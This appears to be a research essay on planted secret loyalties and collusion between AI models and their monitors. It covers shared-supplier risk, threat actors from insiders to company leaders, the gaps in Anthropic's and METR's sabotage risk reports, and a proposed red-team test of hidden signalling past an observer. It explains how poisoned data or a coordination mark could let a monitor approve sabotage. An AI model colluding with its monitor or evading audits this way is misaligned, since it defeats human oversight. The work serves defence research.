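A developer could instead try to repeat one training run exactly, with the same data, software and random numbers. If the hardware allowed an exact match, this check would confirm that the recorded inputs produced the model, and it would expose anyone who had secretly edited the weights afterwards. But it would also reproduce the effects of any poisoned data. Wheeler's method has the same limit, since it shows that a program matches its source code but not that the source code is harmless. People can at least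 read a compiler's source code, but they can't read trillions of words of training data and work out how the model will respond to every mark.

The nearest practical substitute is to train a second monitor from a different base model on separately collected data, then compare the two monitors' decisions. They would often disagree for innocent reasons, so a disagreement would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove tampering.

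### What several suppliers can prevent

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends using several suppliers for safeguards as well as for AI systems. Governments should get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate, and defenders may need independently sourced monitors. This would block many attacks made through one company's base model, staff or training pipeline.

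As a rough illustration using the invented probabilities, suppose 0.015 of the shared risk of 0.02 comes from inside the company and 0.005 from poisoned public text. If the trusted model comes from another company, the probability of compromising all three components falls from about 0.02 to 0.007. If all three come from different companies, it falls to 0.006. Most of the remaining risk comes from the public text, which changing suppliers does not remove.

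Banerjee's claim that secret loyalties are uncorrelated between companies is therefore more convincing for attacks by an insider at one company than for attacks through public data. An attacker who reached a business that sells training data to several AI companies could also defeat the arrangement.

Different brand names are weak evidence of different origins. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. There may be an innocent explanation, but a customer who used one to check the other would have had almost no protection against shared mistakes.

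The risk also depends on how the developer combines the checks. If three monitors decide by majority vote, an attacker needs to compromise only two. If each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is 2.8%. If any one monitor can stop the work, the attacker needs to compromise all three, and the chance drops to 0.1%.

Engineers have long used this stricter rule in systems that have a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe controls on the Airbus A310's wings that ran two separately written programs and disconnected when their results differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when two programs disagreed.

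The same rule would give an AI developer more false alarms. If each of three honest monitors wrongly objects to 2% of tasks, independently of the others, at least one will wrongly object to about 6%. Somebody has to examine those tasks, and if that takes too long, the developer may start to ignore objections from a single monitor, which would remove the protection.

A company that uses a competitor's model as a monitor may also have to show it confidential code or details of unreleased models, and the competitor's model may be less capable. If one company's models become far more capable than the rest, its customers will have to choose between a capable monitor from the same company and an independent one that may miss subtle harm.

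### What an older or weaker trusted model costs

A developer can get some independence without another supplier by using an older model as the trusted one. If the developer finished training that model and stored a copy securely before the attacker gained access, the attacker can't have taught it the mark. This doesn't protect against an attacker who already had access by then.

Even a weak trusted model can carry a planted response. Approving code with a particular mark requires no planning, and small models can learn simple responses of this kind. Developers may trust a model because it isn't capable enough to plan sabotage or hide a harmful goal. That is a reasonable argument against misalignment that arises naturally, but it gives little reason to rule out a planted response. Weakness alone doesn't protect a trusted model from an attacker, though its age can if the attacker is recent.

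A weaker model is also worse at checking difficult work. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

Suppose a working model answers 95% of questions correctly and the trusted model only 80%. If the trusted model rejects every answer that differs from its own, it must reject at least 15 correct answers for every 100 questions. In practice it may reject fewer, because finding a flaw in an answer can be easier than producing the answer. But the gap between the two models will tend to grow as the developer releases new working models and keeps the same trusted one.

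An attacker also has more time to test harmful acts against a trusted model that never changes, and to find ones that the model misses even though nobody has tampered with it. The developer could replace the trusted model regularly, but would need new evidence each time that the attacker hadn't reached the replacement.

### Evidence for a claim of independence

Testing alone can't supply that evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA study, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need, and that no one can simply assume it. By the same arithmetic as for rare triggers, testers would need about 3 billion trials without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion uses, and a planted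 mark might never appear in those trials.

A developer therefore needs provenance evidence, meaning records of where each model came from and who could have changed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of which training data a company used and where it originated. To support a claim that two models are independent, the records for both would have to cover at least the following:

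- **Ancestry.** The records should identify each model's base model, as well as every model that wrote, filtered or graded its training data. A shared ancestor several generations back still counts.
- **Data.** They should show which documents both models learned from and when the developer collected them. They need to cover the whole dataset, because Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples can have a much stronger effect when mixed with clean ones.
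- **Access.** They should list everyone who could change the data, software or weights, including executives and outside contractors. Nobody should be able to change both models alone, and nobody with access to a model should be able to alter its logs.
- **Storage.** A digital fingerprint made when training ended can show whether the model in use is the same one. The developer has to keep the fingerprint somewhere that an attacker with access to the model can't reach.
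- **Checking tools.** The records should also cover the filters, auditing models and software that produced the evidence. Otherwise the developer may repeat the mistake of Thompson's victim.

Measurements of the models' behaviour can support these records. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions together to measure how much the answers had in common. They corrected for simple similarities in which characters the models used. The shared-failure score, where zero means no more overlap than chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different.

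A developer could use this method to avoid an obviously poor choice of monitor, though even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance. Behaviour can provide stronger evidence against independence than for it. If two models from supposedly separate sources give the same wrong answer almost every time, the developer should doubt the records, or at least check what is missing from them.

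Good records let an outsider check each claim, such as whether the two models share a base or whether one engineer could alter both. They don't prove that nobody reached both models, because an attacker may have used a route that no one thought to record. Checking these claims is still more useful than estimating the probability of joint compromise. In the illustrative example, a shared cause that accounts for only 1% of each component's risk would double that probability, and no set of logs could measure a share that small.

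## Who could plant such a scheme, and whether risk reports count it

How good a developer's records have to be depends on who might want to get around them. A log that employees can't alter may not stop a chief executive who can order someone to switch it off. Banerjee and Aarne judge how likely four kinds of attacker are to try. They consider states the most likely, because states have strategic reasons, large budgets and a record of sabotaging sensitive technology. They rate company insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely, although terrorists have less chance of success. They think current AI systems probably can't carry out such an attack but may soon be able to. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money with less effort from ransomware or from stealing a model.

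These judgements concern tampering with one model. The table applies them to a scheme involving a working model, its monitor and a trusted model. It also lists company leaders separately from other insiders. The entries on reach are inferences from each attacker's access.

| Attacker | Access | Models within reach | What might deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outsider who poisons public text** | Websites and public code, but nothing inside the company | Any model whose developer collects the text, but the attacker can't choose which | Prosecution, or military retaliation against a terrorist group |
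| **Employee** | The data, software or weights that the job involves | The models that the employee's own team builds, and others with help | Prosecution, civil liability and the loss of a career |
| **Company leader** | Authority over every team, and often power to override security rules | All the company's models, and the records about them | The same laws, but few people inside the company can enforce them |
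| **State** | Network intrusion, recruited employees and compromised suppliers | Possibly all three, even at different companies | Diplomatic costs, sanctions and retaliation |
| **Misaligned AI system** | Whatever the developer lets it use, including training data | Its successors and any other model it helps to train | Retraining or shutdown, if it has goals that these would frustrate |

### Why a second model is harder to reach

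An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with a single model, but to plant a coordination scheme, the attacker must get matching material into at least two models and have some idea of which models the developer will use together.

Targeting the second model takes an outsider almost no extra work, because the same web pages can end up in the training data of both. But the outsider has little control over whether either model learns the signal. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of learning a signal from public text and keeping it. If the chances for two models are independent, both will have the signal 1% of the time. That figure could be as high as 10% if the same factors determine whether each model learns it. The outsider may also never find out whether the monitor learned its part, since the public usually can't put questions to a company's internal monitor.

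Outsiders also have a limited way to influence later training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that some developers train on users' ratings of a model's answers, which anyone can submit. But those ratings mainly affect models that the public uses, so they are a poor way to influence a monitor.

An employee has more control but may need help. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any change to training data and any release of a model. Suppose two people must approve each change, and separate teams build the working model, the monitor and the trusted model. One dishonest approver needs one accomplice to tamper with a single model but five to tamper with all three. If each accomplice has an independent 30% chance of reporting the plan (an invented figure), the chance that it stays secret is 70% with one accomplice but only 17% with five. Separate teams could therefore add a lot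 to an employee's risk. If all three models share a base model, however, the employee can tamper with that and needs only one accomplice.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing data filtering among teams so that no ordinary employee understands all of it. They accept that this may produce worse filters and leave knowledge of the whole process with a few people, who would then be best placed to plant a scheme.

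A state can combine several routes, such as recruiting an employee at one company and breaking into another's network. But even a state has a limited supply of unknown software flaws to exploit, and Banerjee and Aarne think it may not want to use them on less important targets. A scheme that spans two companies could use up more of these flaws and give investigators two places to discover the operation.

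### Why company leaders may be the greatest risk

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, concludes that the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk of secret loyalties. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people, who may refuse an order or report it. Today, a chief executive who wants to tamper with a model similarly depends on engineers.

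That protection disappears if the company replaces its engineers with AI systems that obey the chief executive. Without anyone else knowing, the executive could tell those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and each generation could then do the same to its successor. Military systems might eventually inherit the loyalty and help the executive seize power.

Forethought gives an example of how a company might unintentionally make this possible. A leading AI project builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The finished system will therefore obey unethical instructions if they are legal, which could include an instruction to insert a secret loyalty into its successor.

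Forethought doesn't discuss coordination schemes, but its argument seems even stronger for them. In the earlier example, the employee's main problem was needing five accomplices. An executive with obedient AI engineers doesn't need any accomplices, and can give matching instructions to the systems that build the working model, the monitor and the trusted model.

The argument concerns AI systems far more capable than today's, and it depends on how much of the work people still do. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, lists mandatory human review of code among the company's safeguards. As long as a company enforces such a rule, a leader who wants to change its training software still has to deceive or recruit someone.

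Leaders also have less direct access to models than some of their staff. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers handle training data and weights every day without attracting the attention that an executive would. They still single out executives for scrutiny, especially if one company suddenly pulls ahead. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence of what can happen when power is concentrated and unaccountable. These cases make misconduct by leaders easy to believe, but they are little help in estimating how often an executive would tamper with a model.

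Forethought's ranking therefore conflicts less with Banerjee and Aarne's than it appears to. Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely to attempt an attack, while Forethought considers a future in which a leader no longer needs other people's help. An employee or a state might be the more likely culprit now, and leaders might become a larger part of the risk as companies automate their research.

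Forethought recommends security that works even against senior executives, but accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. Government oversight is harder for one person to remove. Forethought also suggests that some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards might help.

At least one company has accepted part of this argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, took effect in February. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy requires security against insiders. Its explicit mention of chief executives comes in a nonbinding recommendation about which insiders the industry should guard against.

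### Models that tamper with their successors

A misaligned AI system might use its ordinary work to corrupt later models. Anthropic (2025) assessed this possibility in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which the company sometimes used to write or edit training data. Anthropic considered such an attack unlikely, mainly because it had found almost no sign that the model had a motive. The attack would also need much more data than the model could produce in one conversation. Automatic filters covered much of the training data, and employees regularly checked samples, but Anthropic said these measures could not rule the attack out.

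Anthropic also doubted that large amounts of poison too subtle to detect could cause serious harm, because the poison would have to compete with clean data and would work only if both models had the same starting point. *Phantom Transfer*, published the following year, supports the first reason, because its attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. But it weakens the second, because the planted attitudes passed between unrelated models.

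METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the overall risk was low but questioned how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of poisoning its data. METR said the difficulty probably depended on the company's precautions, and thought current systems might be capable of sabotage if there were none.

Anthropic kept the same pathway in its Opus 4.6 report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR mostly agreed that the pathway added little risk, but thought Anthropic relied too heavily on an alignment audit that was not sensitive enough to give strong assurance about the model's motives.

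A person could also start this chain by corrupting one model, which then corrupts its successors. Anthropic's analysis covers the model's actions but excludes the person's.

### What the risk reports include and exclude

Anthropic limits both reports to harm caused largely by a model's own actions. In the pilot report, it excluded threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role", and it repeated the exclusion in the Opus 4.6 report. It gave no reason alongside either statement.

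Human attackers still appear elsewhere in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic says that data poisoning or other deliberate sabotage of training could substantially change a model's alignment, and that it cannot definitively rule this out. It expects narrow backdoors from poisoned data to be especially hard to catch. It also says its safeguards might work somewhat less well if the poisoned data included instructions to coordinate.

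Anthropic questions how useful those instructions would be, since the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen. This objection is reasonable for an elaborate plan but much weaker for a simple signal, because a monitor that approves anything with a certain mark needs to adapt very little.

In the same report, Anthropic considers it unlikely that Claude models would collude to hide evidence of misalignment when they grade, score and monitor other Claude models. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, many of them chosen without using the models' scores, and saw no signs of deliberate tampering with the scores. Anthropic also tested whether a model would favour its own work when told whose work it was grading, and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no such preference.

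The manual review is the more useful evidence against a planted scheme, because it does not depend on an honest grader. But it covered only some of the tests, and reviewers could easily miss a rare signal. The self-preference test is weak evidence against a planted mark, since a model with no general preference for its own work might still respond to the mark.

METR came close to describing a planted scheme in its 2026 review. Anthropic had argued that its monitors would probably notice if one model tried to spread a harmful goal to others. METR replied that a coordination signal, or a prompt that triggers misalignment, might plausibly work on the monitors too, though it called this a minor issue. METR also recommended using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people checking the results, partly to reduce the risk of collusion.

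The table summarises how the four documents treat each subject.

| Document | Tampering by people | Tampering by a model | Collusion between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pilot report | Excluded, with no reason given alongside | Included | No section on it |
| METR, review of the pilot | Not discussed | Questions the assessment of difficulty | Not discussed |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 report | Excluded, but acknowledged as a limitation | Included | Included and considered unlikely |
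| METR, review of the Opus 4.6 report | Not discussed | Questions the reliance on the alignment audit | Raised as a minor issue |

METR was reviewing the case Anthropic had made, so its omission of human attackers doesn't mean it thinks they are unimportant. Anthropic's pilot has no section on collusion, but that isn't evidence that anyone decided to exclude the subject.

If Forethought's argument is right, Anthropic's exclusion of human attackers will become harder to defend as AI systems gain more power.

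### Evidence that assumes nobody tampered

Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible", and METR agrees. Some of the evidence for that conclusion is much weaker if somebody has tampered with the model.

One argument is that Anthropic's earlier models caused no serious trouble, and that Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor in training and capability. Anthropic acknowledges that deliberate sabotage could break this pattern. METR says it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use in which no major incident occurred. That record is useful evidence about faults that appear often, but it provides very little evidence about how a model would respond to a signal that nobody has yet sent.

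Anthropic also cites its own difficulty in making misaligned models for research. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a model with a consistent harmful goal. In one experiment, researchers needed intensive extra training to stop a model from confessing its planted objective. These results give some reassurance that a model won't acquire such a goal by accident, but a designer could do the extra training on purpose.

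Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 makes too many ordinary mistakes to hide a harmful goal across many tests. It sees no way for a model of this ability to hide one reliably without extensive training in doing so, and says no such training took place. Anthropic can be confident about the training it ordered, but if an attacker might have altered the process, it also needs records that would reveal the change.

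Other evidence, about the limits of a model's abilities, applies better to planted schemes. Opus 4.6 had trouble with long software projects, which would limit some harmful plans wherever the goal came from. But these limits can also depend on training. Anthropic did not train the model to hide a harmful side task before testing whether it could, and METR expects that such training could raise its scores.

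### Who should estimate the risk

There are good reasons to leave deliberate attacks to a company's security team. Its staff know how to restrict access, investigate employees and respond to intruders. They can stop an attack before it changes a model, whereas an alignment team mostly studies the model afterwards. The two jobs also require different evidence, because an alignment team can learn about a model's motives by testing it, but can't learn that way how many foreign agents work for the company.

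Another problem is that publishing a detailed account of how well a company detects tampering would help an attacker prepare. Anthropic already withholds some text from its public reports, and METR considered one passage in the Opus 4.6 report sensitive for operational security. A chapter on human attackers might need so many cuts that outsiders could learn little from it.

Any estimate would also be very uncertain. In the pilot, Anthropic said it did not understand even the included pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. Attackers who adapt to the defences would make estimation even harder.

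But leaving a threat out of the estimate has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. Let *t* be the probability that somebody has planted a scheme, *r*₀ the risk of catastrophe if nobody has, and *r*₁ the risk if somebody has. Then:

**Total risk = (1 − *t*)*r*₀ + *t* × *r*₁**

Suppose the risk is 0.1% without tampering (*r*₀) and 10% if somebody planted a scheme (*r*₁). These invented values show how much tampering could change the total risk. If there is a 1% chance that somebody planted a scheme, the total is about 0.2%, twice the risk without tampering. At 5%, it is about 0.6%. If *r*₁ were only 0.2%, because other safeguards would stop the attack anyway, even a 5% chance of tampering would barely change the total. A company that leaves deliberate attacks out of its risk estimate can't tell which of these situations it is in.

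The security team is better placed to estimate *t*, including the chance that one person could access both the working model and the monitor, while the alignment team is better placed to estimate *r*₁ by testing what two prepared models could do. If neither team has to combine the estimates, each may assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

Existing security work may also focus more on protecting AI systems against theft than against secret changes, as Banerjee and Aarne argue. In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic describes limits on how much data can leave its systems. These limits make a model's weights harder to steal, but they wouldn't stop an attacker from bringing poisoned data in. Anthropic says it has other measures against sabotage of training, but its overall risk estimate excludes human attackers.

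The stronger case is for keeping security teams responsible for preventing deliberate attacks while including what they know in the company's assessment of total risk. The company could publish one figure that assumes nobody tampered with its models and another that does not, with only a general explanation of the difference. Its existing format need not prevent this, since its August 2026 report is organised by threat model and gives an overall level of risk for each, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

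Even if risk reports covered deliberate attacks, the problem of who checks the company's leaders would remain. Security teams answer to executives, and outside reviewers often depend on what the company tells them. For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained or modified the model to silently reduce certain dangerous capabilities. METR then interviewed one employee who had not seen the company's answers and found no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 review, but METR says it made only one change in response to Anthropic's checks, making a minor point less revealing.

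These arrangements may be reasonable for reviewing what a model might do on its own, but they offer much less protection against an executive who has tampered with the models and can also influence the company's answers. To estimate that part of *t*, a reviewer would need access to training records and staff that the executive could not revoke, and the right to publish without the company's consent.

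## How a test could include a planted scheme

To include deliberate attacks in its risk estimate, a company would need to know how much better two models coordinate when somebody has prepared them. Researchers could measure the difference with a harmless task, because even a trivial one can show whether two models can coordinate unnoticed.

### One task under three conditions

Suppose one model sees a number from 1 to 100 and then writes a short weather report. A second model reads the report and tries to name the number. An observer also reads the report and raises an alarm if it seems to contain a hidden message. The two models succeed if the second names the right number and the observer raises no alarm. If the second model guessed at random, it would be right 1% of the time.

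Researchers would run the task with the same two models under three conditions:

- **No agreement.** The prompt tells both models what they are trying to do, but not how.
- **Agreement in the prompt.** The prompt also gives both models a code.
- **Agreement learned in training.** Both models learned the code beforehand, and the prompt doesn't mention it.

The observer never sees the prompts, but it has everything else a developer would have, including copies of both models.

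An observer could stop every message by flagging every report, so success rates mean little without the rate of false alarms. The researchers should mix in ordinary reports that the same models wrote when they had no number to pass on. They can then adjust the observer until it wrongly flags the same share of ordinary reports in each condition. A 1% share might suit a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day and can investigate ten false alarms.

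Let *s*₀, *s*ₚ and *s*ₜ be the success rates with no agreement, with an agreement in the prompt and with one learned in training, all at the same rate of false alarms. Then:

**gap = *s*ₜ − *s*₀ = (*s*ₚ − *s*₀) + (*s*ₜ − *s*ₚ)**

The first bracket is the models' gain from having an agreement at all, and the second is their gain or loss from having learned it rather than just read it.

### What a small or large gap would mean

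The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Success rate with 1% false alarms (invented) | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 30% | 2% |
| Agreement in the prompt | 33% | 25% |
| Agreement learned in training | 35% | 60% |
| **Gap** | **5 points** | **58 points** |

If the gap is small, existing tests for collusion between two interacting models are a reasonable guide to a designed attack, at least on similar tasks.

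If the gap is large, those tests miss most of the danger. A developer who had seen only the 2% success rate might have decided that the monitor was safe to use. Putting the code in the prompt would reveal only 23 of the 58 percentage points, so even a test with a scripted scheme would greatly understate the problem. If the prompt alone had raised the success rate to nearly 60%, testers would not need to train any models.

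A small gap isn't always good news, because the observer may be failing even against models with no preparation. Success rates of 90%, 93% and 95%, for example, would also give a gap of 5 points. A developer also can't add 58 points to the result of another test, because a gap measured with weather reports may be quite different from one measured with computer code.

With 1,000 rounds in each condition, chance could shift a measured gap of 5 points by about 4 points either way. More rounds would narrow that range, but the result would still apply to only one trained pair, so researchers would need to train several pairs.

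Researchers would also need to check that the code itself made the difference. Extra training might change how well two models coordinate, so some pairs should receive the same amount of training on something unrelated. Other pairs should learn codes that don't match. If the code matters, these pairs should do about as well as pairs with no agreement. In a similar check in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger replaced the real principal in their questions with four other politicians. The loyalty appeared in 4% to 8% of answers, compared with 18% for the real principal.

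### Which models to pair

Models often coordinate fairly well without an agreement. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of one model that knew they were playing a copy but could not communicate. They scored above the Nash equilibrium in most kinds of two-player game but were far less reliable in team games. An experiment with two models might therefore understate how much an agreement adds when a working model, a monitor and a trusted model all have to cooperate.

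The result of a test also depends on which models are paired. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) used a game called Cat and Dog, in which a light can serve as a signal. Gemini 3 Pro consistently took "light on" to mean "cat", so its copies could coordinate with each other, but models without this convention coordinated badly with it. When different models played together, they scored well below the 5 points available from a safe option. Some smaller models did worse when they reasoned more, because they more often wrongly assumed a shared convention.

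Researchers should therefore measure the gap both for copies of one model and for models from different companies.

### Red teams and blue teams

Whoever runs the test also has to decide what the attacker may do in the training condition and how the developer may respond. Tom Davidson's data-poisoning note for Forethought proposes experiments that would help, in which a red team tries to plant a harmful behaviour in a model and a blue team tries to detect it. The red team wins if the model passes the blue team's checks and then misbehaves in use.

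The misbehaviour can be a harmless stand-in. Forethought suggests having the model print a fixed phrase, so that research can focus on detection rather than on how much damage a model can do. False alarms count against the blue team, since most real training runs will contain no planted scheme.

Davidson describes three levels of protection that a company might have, and suggests how to divide additional research effort among them.

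| | Nobody can swap the deployed model for another | Audits of the trained model | Tamper-proof records of all training data | Suggested share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 40% |
| **Plan B** | Yes | Yes | No | About 55% |
| **Plan C** | No | Yes | No | About 5% |

Davidson suspected in January 2026 that the leading AI companies were in the position of Plan C. He considers it the most dangerous of the three, but gives it the least research effort. An attacker who can replace the audited model doesn't need to poison any data, and better audits won't help because nobody audits the replacement. The company has to fix its security. Research can still demonstrate the danger, which might push companies towards the other plans.

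He thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, since very capable AI could speed up the engineering needed to track all the data. That is a reason to study Plan A, but a company with complete records already has a strong advantage, so there is less risk for research to remove.

Plan B gets the largest share because it is urgent. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies may not have the records ready, and the risk without them is much higher. Davidson expects Plan B to prove inadequate in the end, so he would devote more of this research to forecasting the risk. The percentages are his rough judgment.

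The programme is about single models, but Davidson makes one direct comparison with collusion. A blue team can trust a password-triggered model's work as long as the password is absent. Davidson likens this to a misaligned model that commits sabotage only when it sees a particular collusion signal.

In a version of the test for coordination, the red team would plant matching responses in two models and win only if both models gave those responses in use. Under Plan A, the blue team could look for suspicious material that appears in both models' training data. Under Plan B, it could examine only the two finished models.

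### Who moves last

A planted scheme is more likely to pass an audit if the red team can run the audit first. Suppose each version of the scheme has an independent 5% chance of passing. If the red team can test 50 versions, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes, which it can then use. If the blue team chooses its audit after the red team has committed to a version, that version has a 5% chance of passing.

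Davidson's procedure separates these advantages. The blue team first freezes its methods while the red team attacks them. If the attack fails, the red team gets more help, such as more poisoned data, a chance to rehearse against the frozen methods, or access to the internals of a partly trained model. Once the red team wins, it freezes its method and the blue team looks for a defence against it. The aim is a set of defences that also works against attacks nobody has tried yet.

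A blue team that moves last can change the model as well as the audit. Davidson asks whether the blue team could remove an unknown password by training in several of its own and then training them all out, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. The blue team could also break a coordination scheme by retraining or replacing just one of the two models, an option his note doesn't discuss.

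Real attackers may act before or after the developer. An outsider who poisons public text acts months before the developer's last round of training and audits, while an insider who can swap the model after the audit acts after the developer. Anyone who publishes a gap should therefore state who moved last and what each side knew. The 58-point gap in the invented example might fall to 10 points if the observer could change its methods after the red team had finished, and both figures would be correct for their own situations.

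### Whether the test resembles a real attack

Researchers plant flaws in models, called model organisms, so that they know what an audit should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that when misalignment arises naturally, researchers often don't know the true answer and have difficulty controlling for other influences. A real coordination scheme would also be planted, which weakens the critics' objection that a planted flaw may differ from a natural one. But a scheme that a researcher plants quickly may still differ from one that a patient attacker plants.

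A planted scheme may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that training had left marks on their internal activity, even when the models were reading unrelated text. An AI investigator with access to those marks was more than 30 times better at identifying the details of the training than investigators that could only question the models. Training on more varied data mostly removed the marks, so a method that finds narrowly trained flaws may miss a flaw that an attacker plants by poisoning a small part of a normal training run.

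Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations. They matched the models for how often the habit appeared, but some were much easier to diagnose than others, depending on how they had learned it. Models that had learned it during a realistic version of ordinary post-training were often among the hardest to diagnose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, also found large differences between training methods in a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours.

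Careless training can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 existing model organisms that had lost some of their general ability. One method of reading a model's internal activity tended to work better the more of that ability the model recovered. They propose checking that the planted behaviour appears when it should, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its answers and internal activity still look natural. In a coordination test, both models would have to pass these checks.

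Researchers need to check that a planted scheme operates, because one that never does looks the same as one that is well hidden. The three models that Lamerton and Roger trained on diluted data showed their loyalty in more than half of the conversations designed to trigger it, but in only 3 of 300 automated audits. A researcher who relied on those audits alone could not have told a stealthy model from one whose training had barely worked. Researchers also need to check the grading. The AI judge in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 cases, and all five errors were false alarms.

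Size is a more difficult problem, because the submarine models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. Larger models might widen the gap by using a planted code more skilfully, or narrow it by improvising better without one. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found that a model's size did not predict how well it coordinated, so researchers can't safely extrapolate from small models. Outsiders can test any model they can buy access to in the two conditions that need only a prompt, but they would usually need the developer's cooperation to train a code into a leading model.

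Testers may also choose the wrong scheme. If theirs is clumsier than a real attacker's, the measured gap will be too small. If it's too elaborate for any attacker to plant unnoticed, the gap will overstate the practical danger. Several teams could design schemes separately, under the same limits on access and data, and report the largest gap any of them achieved.

### What to publish

Research on planted schemes could help attackers. When Kwon and colleagues posted *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* in May 2026, a commenter objected that it seemed "very dual use". One co-author, who was not speaking for the others, agreed but argued that researchers could reduce the danger by building model organisms and publishing what they learned from studying them, but not how they made them. The co-author wanted defences to be mature by the time real attacks appeared, and knew of no better way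 to develop them than testing them against artificial attacks.

Work on such tests has already begun. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* describes plans to build models with secret loyalties and test defences on them. MATS's description of a mentored research project, *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, includes the question of how someone could install a secret loyalty that evades human oversight, and the answer would be useful to both defenders and attackers.

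Biologists have faced a similar problem. According to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), a 2004 report identified seven research activities that could make biological weapons easier to develop. The US government responded by creating an advisory board on biosecurity, and journal publishers worked together on rules for publishing sensitive research.

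For the weather-report experiment, researchers could publish everything about the two conditions that involve no special training. For the third, they could publish the success rates, the false alarms and the observer's methods, but withhold the training material. Using a harmless task reduces the risk of misuse somewhat, but a method that trains two models to pass on a number might also train them to pass on something harmful.

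If the researchers keep the scheme secret, readers can't tell whether a small gap means that planted schemes add little or that the researchers planted a poor one. A second team could repeat the work without publishing the scheme and report whether it got the same result.

Whether to share the trained models is harder to settle. The agenda calls for researchers to release model organisms, under standards for responsible disclosure, so that everyone can test defences on the same examples. But releasing a trained pair might also reveal part of how it was trained, because the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built recovers poisoned training examples from a model's files. Giving the models only to vetted teams would reduce that risk, but fewer people could then look for defences.
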